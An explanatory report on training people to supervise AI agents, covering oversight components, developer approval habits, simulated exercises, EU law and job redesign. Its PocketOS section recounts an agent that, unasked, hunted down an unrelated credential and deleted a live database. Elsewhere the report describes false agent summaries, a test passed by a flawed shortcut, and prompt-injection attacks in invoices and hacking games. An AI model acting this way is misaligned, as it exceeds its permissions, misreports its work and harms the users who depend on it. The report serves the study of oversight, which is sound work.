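# Teaching people to supervise AI agents with AI tutors and simulated scenarios

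## What people do when they supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer and stops, an agent with a company's passwords can change the company's records. An agent's supervisor is the person who gives it a task and must then limit, watch, correct or stop it.

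One proposal for training supervisors is to let them practise on simulated agents designed to fail, in an environment where nothing has real effects, while an AI tutor runs the scenario and gives feedback. Two rival proposals are to redesign the supervisor's job so that it depends less on constant attention, and to have software do the routine checks. Judging these proposals requires some idea of what supervising an agent involves and where it goes wrong.

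### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find customers whom the billing system charged twice and to refund them. The agent's language model turns the request into a plan: read the payment records, pick out the duplicates, issue refunds, and write to the customers. It carries out each step through a tool call, an instruction in a format that other software can execute. The model receives the result of each call before it produces the next one, so it can change the plan as it goes. At the end, the agent delivers a report and leaves an action log, a record of what it did, which often mixes its actions with its own account of why it took them.

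Errors can enter at each translation. The agent may read "charged twice" as "bought twice", or it may plan correctly and then query the wrong table. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap" (*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society). They stress that the user delegates discretion as well as labour, since the agent decides how to reach the goal.

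A manager can steer an agent before a run, monitor it during the run, and audit its work afterward. To steer, the manager states the goal, chooses which accounts the agent can reach, and caps each refund at $100. To monitor, the manager can watch the output, interrupt the agent, or answer approval prompts, which are the agent's requests for permission to take one particular action. To audit, the manager compares the refunds with the bank's records and reverses the wrong ones. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

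Auditing also takes more work than it sounds. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about which two U.S. presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider such explanations poor evidence because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

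### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. From it they argue that putting a person "in the loop" achieves little unless four components are present:

- Knowledge is an adequate understanding of the agent's capabilities, limits and typical failures, and of its controls.
- Observation means seeing and interpreting enough of the agent's work, including its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output.
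- Control is the power to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data or by forbidding certain actions.
- Intervention means stepping in early enough to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong. Yet in the products Passi and Singh examined, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done.

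In one laboratory case, researchers gave an agent tracking data from fruit flies and asked it to compare the flies' speed with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed the test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the procedure. An approval button would not have helped, because the reviewer had to look at the steps and know how biologists average such data. That knowledge comes more from fly biology than from AI, which is a problem for any general course in supervising agents.

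### What developers do in practice

Most research on supervisors is about software developers, who adopted agents early. Software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers of the AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Developers put in much of their effort before the agent starts. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw their workflow. Starting from an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, the researchers identified seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach (sending the agent corrections), Manual Fix, and Update Assets (writing lessons into files that guide the agent next time). The older account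 has no equivalent of Wait, in which the agent runs while the developer does something else, such as planning another task or, in one case, watching YouTube. The team also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which developers said a thorough plan allowed them to stop watching the agent, sometimes for days.

It is less clear how much people still monitor agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that 17 developers interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched agents in real time. Most of them delegated small tasks that finished quickly, which may explain the result, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers a year later, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Anthropic's usage records, which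 don't rely on self-reports, show that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption counts don't measure how many bad actions users failed to stop.

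When the work comes back, developers rely on shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four:

- They treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did.
- They accept passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trust the agent in areas they do not know themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could read in full, and the first three do catch some errors. The fourth is harder to defend because it means supervisors trust the agent most where they are least able to check its work. One interviewee had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

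Developers review approval prompts less carefully than code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Some of these quick approvals are harmless, because a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look. It is harder to excuse the 21% who often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the company had replaced prompts with automated screening as the default on several plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

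Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap persisted when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't establish cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people more careful. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, less often approved destructive commands or requests for sensitive files without close review.

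Supervisors also get more experience with some failures than with others. About 65% of the developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the data.

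The first chance to prevent the loss came before the task began. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created an access token, which is a password for software, to add and remove web domains. The same token could delete stored data anywhere in the account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written the next day, Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project or environment did exist, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token could have kept the agent away from the live data. A second chance to protect the data was to store the token where the agent could not access it. Crane had taken one precaution, which was to write rules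 telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But such rules are only text that the model processes along with everything else, and no software enforced them.

On the Friday, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch of login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. A supervisor reading along could have stopped it at that point. The agent then searched for a token and found Crane's in a file unrelated to the task. This search was another visible warning, perhaps the clearest, because the agent had gone outside its task to look for credentials. Crane's post does not give the length of the search, so it is unknown how much time a supervisor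 would have had to intervene.

The agent used the token to send one request to Railway's API, which programs use to give the service commands. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and Crane mentions no approval prompt from Cursor. A prompt would have been the last chance to prevent the deletion, but a weak one, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not show that the data was live. Crane was at his computer, but he told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that the whole thing took nine seconds. He understood what had happened only when he began to receive texts about failing systems.

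After that a supervisor could only limit the damage. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately. The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway stored them with the volume. A recent copy held elsewhere would have made the loss much less serious, but Crane's was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, later recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (Railway, 2026).

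Crane also did a kind of auditing when he asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The model generated this explanation after the fact, though several headlines called it a confession. The command and the token's permissions are much firmer evidence of what went wrong.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Passi and Singh call someone in this position, who is better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm, a "moral crumple zone." Crane was present and free to intervene, but he did not know what the token could do. Reacting faster would probably not have saved the database. The best chances of saving it were in the permissions and the backups, so an exercise that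 taught people only to watch the agent and stop it would have missed most of what mattered here.

### Errors and measures

Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not warn of it. For example, an agent reports that all tests pass, and the developer does not notice that it also changed a deployment setting that no test covers. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, as when a developer who does not know a software library accepts an agent's insecure use of it.

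Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Take an agent that deletes a needed file about once in every 200 edits. A supervisor who has seen 150 good edits and now approves the rest unread is complacent. If the agent erred once in a million edits and every edit were easy to reverse, the same behaviour might be sensible. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice. (Long reliance on automation may also wear away the skill of catching them.)

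Three numbers help describe how well a supervisor sorts good actions from bad. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 5 would do harm. The base rate, the share of actions that are harmful or wrong, is 0.5%. If the supervisor stops 4 of the 5, the catch rate is 80%. If the supervisor also stops 50 of the 995 harmless actions, the false block rate is about 5%.

Only 4 of the 54 refusals (about 7%) were justified, even though the figures above sound respectable. In general, the justified share of refusals is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate of harmful actions, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false block rate. This share shrinks as harmful actions become rarer. The real base rate in agent work is not known. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, but irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are usually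 fine.

When only 5 of 1,000 actions should be blocked, overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision. A supervisor who approved every action unread would be right 99.5% of the time and catch none of the 5. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because anyone can raise it by blocking more actions. If a training course's results show a higher catch rate but omit the false block rate, its students may only have become more suspicious.

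## The case for practice on simulated agents, and how an exercise works

Advocates of simulated practice argue that supervisors learn little from ordinary work about the failures that matter most. If a supervisor reviews 40 agent actions a day and one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the first dangerous one will arrive, on average, after 250 working days, or about a year. It may look much like the others, and a supervisor who misses it may lose a database, as Crane did at PocketOS. A simulated exercise can show a learner four dangerous actions in half an hour and then reveal which ones the learner missed.

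*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that more testing before release would not remove the need for supervision. Agents are useful because they work out their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take, and testing long sequences is expensive. That is a good reason to have a capable person present while the agent runs. It also makes training harder, because trainers can't list every failure either, and an exercise is worth little if people learn to recognise only the failures it contained.

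Ordinary work also gives people a poor idea of how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose code sometimes had defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence needed to expose these defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A general warning to be careful is unlikely to help someone who believes they have already been careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the developers who knew of incidents were, if anything, quicker to approve. Showing people the particular defect they missed might help more.

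Aviation and healthcare already train people on simulators. The fullest expert argument for training people to work with AI this way is a chapter of the U.S. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Its committee valued simulation partly because trainees can meet events that rarely occur in real work. It held that people should train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so they can cope when the system fails. It also suggested perturbation training, in which a trainer disrupts a task and the team has to adapt. In some direct comparisons, perturbation training worked better than cross-training, in which team members learn each other's duties.

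Most of that evidence came from teams of people, and the committee left open whether the methods would suit people working with AI. Among the ten research gaps it listed was that agents could not fully understand natural language, which is much less of a problem than it was in 2022. Another gap has probably become worse, since trainers have to keep revising their material as AI teammates change. A new model can change an agent's behavior overnight, while the aircraft that a pilot's simulator reproduces stays much the same for years.

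Teachers have begun to make the case too. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, argues that graduates increasingly need to supervise delegated engineering work, so students should repeatedly encounter output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to its context, or correct for the wrong reason. The fruit-fly analysis that passed its test by using one fly belongs to the last type, which ordinary coursework seldom includes. Mahmoud adds that students need independent ways to determine whether the output is right, such as tests, specifications and measurements.

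Three professors at the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School want management courses to prepare people to set goals for agents, review their output and answer for the results, according to EconoTimes' *Carey Professors Urge Business Schools to Adapt Management Training for AI Agents*. In one of their classes, students built trading bots that at first ignored the order in which events had happened. After the students added rules about order, the strategy returned 17.2% in the exercise, compared with an earlier loss of 4%. The students found and corrected a fault in an automated system, but a profit in a classroom simulation is little evidence of whether they would stop a bad trade by someone else's agent.

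This makes practice reasonable to try, but experiments need to test whether people who encounter planted failures (mistakes put into an agent's behaviour on purpose) then catch more real failures.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives employers a legal reason to train supervisors, though a weaker one than some vendors suggest. Article 4, which covers AI systems of every kind, used to require companies that provide or use them to ensure their staff's AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced that with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

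A stricter duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The July regulation kept that wording but postponed the duty from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The duty probably would not apply to an agent that writes code or issues refunds, because the high-risk category depends largely on what a system is for.

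Article 14, on the design of high-risk systems, comes closest to a list of what supervisors need to learn. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A lecture can make people aware of that tendency without changing what they do, but learners can practise the other skills.

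Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires simulation or a minimum catch rate. Strata, a company that sells identity software for agents, tells customers that Article 14 requires oversight that is "trained, measurable, and provable", which goes beyond the text. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. Recorded exercise scores would be better evidence of competence than a chart, if they predict how people perform at work.

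### How an exercise works

An exercise begins with a skill narrow enough to score, such as noticing when a supplier's bank details change without the supplier's confirmation. "Supervise an invoice agent" is too broad. The designer may be a person or the AI tutor that will run the exercise. (Separate trials address how well AI tutors teach.) Most of the tools for the later steps come from research on training and testing AI models, so trainers would have to adapt them for people.

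The designer then needs a task in which the failure can happen. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by working backwards from the harm. The program picks one of ten kinds of harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, and a set of tools whose misuse could cause it. A language model writes a user's request. An agent works on the request while another model simulates the tools' replies, and an evaluator model judges each action. The run continues until the agent does something unsafe.

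In one example, a user asks an agent to post the contents of a file called tweets.txt. The post is harmful only if the file contains something like private information, so the simulator has to put that information in the file. A supervisor who reads only the request will see nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues produced more than 600 scenarios in this way and used them to train agents to act safely. Half of their test scenarios adapted tasks from ToolEmu, an earlier system in which a language model also simulated the tools. The method would give a trainer varied scenarios at low cost. But a model also decided which actions counted as unsafe, and its judgments are a weak answer key for human learners, so someone who knows the work should check them.

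The agent in the exercise can follow a script or run live. A scripted agent makes the same mistakes for every learner, which keeps scores comparable, but it cannot react when a learner questions it or takes away a permission. A live agent can react, but it may not make the planned mistakes, or it may make unplanned ones.

Canale and Soulis (2026) combined the two in *ReplayRCA*. They recorded agents doing back-office work for an imaginary online shop, with traps such as an outdated refund policy, a customer who shares another's name, and a false claim in a support ticket. A supervisor follows the recording, which pauses before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. If the supervisor steps in, the software restores the shop to its exact state at that moment and substitutes the supervisor's action. The original agent then continues live. The supervisors in the study were AI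 models, but a person could take the same role.

Learners should also not be able to spot a planted failure from cues unrelated to the failure itself. In Canale and Soulis's material, 18 of the 25 successful runs came from an agent that produced none of the failed ones, so a supervisor might have recognised those runs by the agent's style. A human learner could pick up the same shortcut, which would be useless at work. The simplest remedy is to use the same agent for both good and bad runs.

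During the run, the learner can approve or deny an action, question the agent, narrow its permissions, pause it, or undo something it has done. How much these powers achieve depends on what the learner can see. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. An exercise can therefore show the learner only a plan in one run, a queue of approval prompts in another, and a finished action log in a third. Questioning the agent also takes practice, because its answer may be wrong. A designer can have the agent give a plausible explanation that the records contradict.

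Scoring should cover more than whether the learner noticed the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also lists the quality of the intervention, the time it took, the mental load and how well things recovered. Canale and Soulis measure the quality of an intervention by its effect:

*repair* = (success rate after the supervisor's action) − (success rate after the agent's original action)

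The software runs the agent five times from each starting point. If the agent completes the task in four of five runs after the supervisor's change and in one of five without it, the repair is worth 80 − 20 = 60 points, minus 5 for interrupting. Subtracting the success rate without the change ensures that supervisors get no credit for rescuing a run that would have recovered anyway. A supervisor who interrupts a run that was going well usually loses 5 points, or more if the interruption spoils the run.

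Skill at explaining failures did not guarantee skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing finished runs that it knew had failed. When it supervised live, without knowing that the runs would fail, it came last of five and scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. If people show a similar gap, studying logs of past failures will be a poor substitute for live practice.

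### Simulated replies or real software

A language model simulates Zhou and colleagues' environment entirely in text, so if the agent asks for a supplier's record, the model makes one up. A sandbox instead runs real software on fake data, such as an accounting program loaded with an invented company. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), simulation by a language model is easy to scale, but the model may invent things or lose track of what has changed, while coded environments behave consistently but usually take a lot of manual work to build. Live services give the most authentic responses, according to *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), but are hard to keep stable and available. They are also a bad place to plant failures.

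*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models lose track of a simulated system's state. Seven models were each given the complete state, one tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the system. The models were right at least 97% of the time when nothing should have changed, but they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases when something should have. With five changes, no model was right in more than 4% of cases.

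These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The models ran without extended reasoning, one wrong field counted as total failure, and some fields, such as timestamps, were impossible to predict without running the code. But Liu and colleagues supplied the current state each time, whereas a simulator in a long exercise may have to keep track of it.

For a trainer, the worst errors are those that look right. In cases with three or more changes where the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. For example, an agent might redirect a supplier's payments to a thief's account, and the simulator might reply that the record has changed but keep the old account number. A suspicious learner who opens the record would then find the old number and approve the next payment. Such an exercise is worse than none because it punishes the learner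 for checking.

A simulator can combine some of the benefits of code and language models. *Gecko* (2026) describes one that checks each tool call, then gives a language model the validated call and the current state of the task so that the simulated reply fits what has already happened. Models can also write the environment as code in advance, so that the program tracks the state during the exercise instead of relying on the model's memory. The 167 environments that Liu and colleagues used came from a system that does this automatically. For supervisor training, it makes sense to use real code for anything the learner may need to verify, such as balances, permissions and logs. A model can write the suppliers' emails and the agent's explanations, where variety helps and small inconsistencies do less damage.

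### An invoice exercise

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. In one exercise it takes 40 actions, 36 of them harmless and 4 of them planted failures. One of the failures uses prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads in order to make it follow someone else's instructions.

| Planted failure | What the agent does | What would reveal it | Learner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
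| Changed payee | Reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and changes the supplier's bank account | The new account does not match the contract | Stopped |
| Excessive permission | Asks for the right to edit all supplier records in order to correct one address | The request is far wider than the task | Stopped |
| Missing alert | Pays an invoice for the second time; the designer has disabled the duplicate warning | The invoice number appears in last week's payments | Missed |
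| False summary | Reports that every invoice matched a purchase order | Two entries in the log have no match | Stopped |

The learner also stops 6 of the 36 harmless actions. The catch rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the false block rate is about 17%. Three of the learner's nine refusals are justified.

Harmful actions are probably far rarer in real work than in the exercise, where they make up 10% of the total. If 5 actions in 1,000 were harmful and the learner kept the same habits, they would stop about 4 of the 5, along with about 166 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the refusals would be justified. Colleagues would soon complain, and the learner might start approving everything. The review should show this calculation, because stopping three failures in the exercise can make over-blocking seem acceptable.

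It should not treat the 75% as a grade, because four failures are too few to measure a person's ability. Someone who catches only half of such failures in the long run would still catch at least three out of four about 31% of the time. Four failures are enough, though, to show how the person went about checking.

The tutor would naturally start with the duplicate payment, which the learner missed by relying on a warning that never came. This is an omission error. Telling the learner to be more vigilant would not help. Instead, the tutor can open last week's payments, point to the repeated invoice number, and rewind the exercise to just before the payment so that the learner can look for duplicates without the warning.

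The false blocks deserve as much time. If five of the six were large payments to long-standing suppliers, each with a matching purchase order, the learner has been treating size as a sign of danger. A changed bank account or a missing purchase order would be a better sign, and the tutor can show why by putting a large legitimate payment beside a small fraudulent one.

Even the learner's successes need review. If the learner only denied the change of bank account, the agent still had the invoice with its hidden instructions and might try again. A better response would be to pause the agent, remove the invoice, call the supplier on a number already on file, and look for the same text in earlier invoices. It would also be better to grant access to only the record that needed correcting than to refuse the permission request outright, because the work could then continue.

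The results then determine the next exercise. This learner might get a run with many large payments and no failures, followed by one in which a different alert is missing. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a similar automated loop, in which a language model sets tasks, plays the user and the tools, judges the results and adapts the difficulty. That loop trains AI models, however, and human learners can get bored or resent being tricked.

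### Learning from delayed outcomes

In real work, nobody would go through the duplicate payment with the supervisor. Someone might find it a month later, when comparing the accounts with the bank statement. By then the supervisor would have made hundreds of other decisions and could easily draw the wrong lesson.

An experiment in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) illustrates the danger. Twenty-six participants played six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many of their five aircraft should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack, and neither always gave the best advice. Players saw their final score at the end of each round.

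Players did best when they sent out their defenders late and gradually, and the timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad round, players who had been attacking early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They had noticed a problem and tried to fix it, but they changed a decision that had little to do with the loss. They made this switch much less often after good rounds.

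Parakh and Feigh plausibly attribute the mistake to delayed feedback, which makes it hard to tell which earlier decision caused a result, but their experiment doesn't establish this. No group received immediate feedback for comparison, and all players could watch the running scores during the game. They also didn't test whether a review would have helped. The experiment supports review only indirectly, by showing that people who know they have failed may still correct the wrong thing.

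In a simulated exercise, a tutor can do what is rarely possible in real work: restore the state before a chosen decision, change only that decision and let the agent continue, using the same kind of replay as Canale and Soulis. A learner who blames the false summary for the lost money can reject the summary earlier and see that the money still disappears, then stop the duplicate payment instead and see that no money is lost. A live agent may act differently each time, so the tutor should run each version several times to separate the decision's effect from chance.

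### Exercises that already exist

Some of the most polished products cast the player as an attacker. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* describes the code-hosting company's free game, in which players try to make a deliberately vulnerable agent, ProdBot, reveal the contents of a password file. Over five levels, ProdBot gains access to a simulated web, outside tools, a lasting memory and a team of six agents, and each addition gives players a new way to attack. Players type ordinary language and need no coding experience. GitHub says that the game takes about two hours and that more than 10,000 developers have played the series it belongs to. It also says that the game builds an instinct for spotting such weaknesses, but offers no measurements to support this.

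In *Prompt Override*, a game by Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis at the University of Malta, the player is a novice hacker who edits parts of the instructions that govern a company's AI system. If a rule forbids assigning a password directly, for example, the player might write that all users already share one. The designers present the game as a way to learn how prompt injection works, but they report no test of what players learned.

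Attacker games probably teach people that a web page or an invoice can contain instructions, which a supervisor needs to know. But they don't teach the harder part of the job, which is telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Every level contains a weakness, so suspicion is always right and there are no harmless actions to block by mistake. The games also concentrate on hostile interference, but an agent can do damage without an attacker, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted the database.

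Fewer of the available examples make the player the supervisor. One is a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's requests. Another is Strata's sandbox, which the company promotes as a place to rehearse approvals of payments, legal agreements and age-restricted services. Strata recommends time limits that depend on the risk, from 15 seconds for a minor action to 15 minutes for a payment, with automatic refusal when time runs out. It also recommends a checklist before approving a critical action, covering the agent's intent, its permissions, the possible damage and the plan for reversing it, followed by a debrief without blame. These features are sensible, but Strata's evidence for them is an analogy with pilot training, and the company reports no catch rates or false block rates.

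Employers may be running exercises of their own. A December 2026 column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes organisations that give loan officers misleading risk recommendations, clinicians false alarms and hiring managers biased shortlists. Participants have to find the error, justify their intervention and record their reasoning. The column names none of the organisations and gives no results.

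## The case for redesigning the supervisor's job first

Simulated practice would mainly help supervisors who don't know what to look for. But Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that most of the trouble comes from agents and jobs that would cause even a well-prepared person to fail. The paper draws on earlier research about automation and reports no new experiment. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society report that set out the four components of oversight.

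### Two jobs at once

Anyone who uses an agent has to both get work out of it and check what it does. A manager who wants the refunds finished by Friday must also hold them up if the list looks wrong. Approval prompts interrupt the work so that the manager can check it, and the quickest way to get back to work is to click yes. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. To judge one step properly, the manager has to remember the goal, know what the agent has already done and foresee where the step leads. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to help with this.

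Approval prompts often omit what a supervisor most needs to know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a single raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Training could teach a supervisor to open the file first, but doing so for hundreds of prompts in a session would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

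Careless approvals may also make later agents harder to supervise. Developers train models partly on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If that approval then counts as a success in training, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which lead to more quick approvals, even if no developer intends this. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and their closest evidence is that users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them.

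A shorter version of the loop needs no retraining. Some permission systems could use a person's past approvals to decide what to allow next. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A system that learned from those approvals might give an agent more freedom because the supervisor was tired.

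### The irony of automation

Much of the argument rests on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who ran industrial plants. Designers who considered these operators unreliable automated as much of the work as they could. They left the operators the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automatic system failed.

Experienced operators who control a plant by hand can change a setting in a few smooth steps, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet must take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who gets an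 approval prompt in the middle of an AI agent's long run doesn't have that time. Operators were also asked to check the results of automation that the company had installed because it did the job better than they did.

Some evidence suggests that people do lose skills in this way. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterward. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort or seen different patients. In another study, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a bad sign for people who supervise agents,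 because almost all of their work is thinking.

Gan and Gan also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Let *m* be the probability of missing an error while an automated checker works, *K* the reviewers' skill and *G* the checker's precision. In their model, over the range they use:

∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

Supervisors with more skill miss fewer errors, but each extra unit of skill helps less as the checker improves. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore pay for less skill when it has a better checker. In a numerical example, improving the checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better checker detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the weaker one. These figures illustrate the model and were not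 measured in a real workplace.

Retraining people after the failure would be too late. If a team loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, the team must start with about 1.37 times the skill it will need (1/0.9³).

Some regulators already require practice. To remain active, a licensed U.S. reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes requiring office workers to work without AI regularly. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

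The founding text of the case for redesign also supports training. In it, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Bainbridge also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

### Changing the job

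Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

- Friction at key moments makes the manager think before approving. The manager might estimate the number of duplicate charges before seeing the agent's list, or answer the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- Better-designed decisions save attention for the cases that need it. Small refunds go through without a prompt, and the agent presents the others as a batch, which makes a customer who appears twice easier to spot.
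- Monitoring shows whether the manager is spending less time on each review while approving as much as ever. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. They would also plant known errors in live work.
- Breaks and rotation limit fatigue. Managers can alternate between refunds with the agent and refunds by hand, which also preserves their skill.
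- Separate roles keep approval away from anyone who benefits from a quick yes, and the company drops targets that reward volume.
- Training covers unaided work, the errors to expect from AI, and how to recognise one's own flagging attention.

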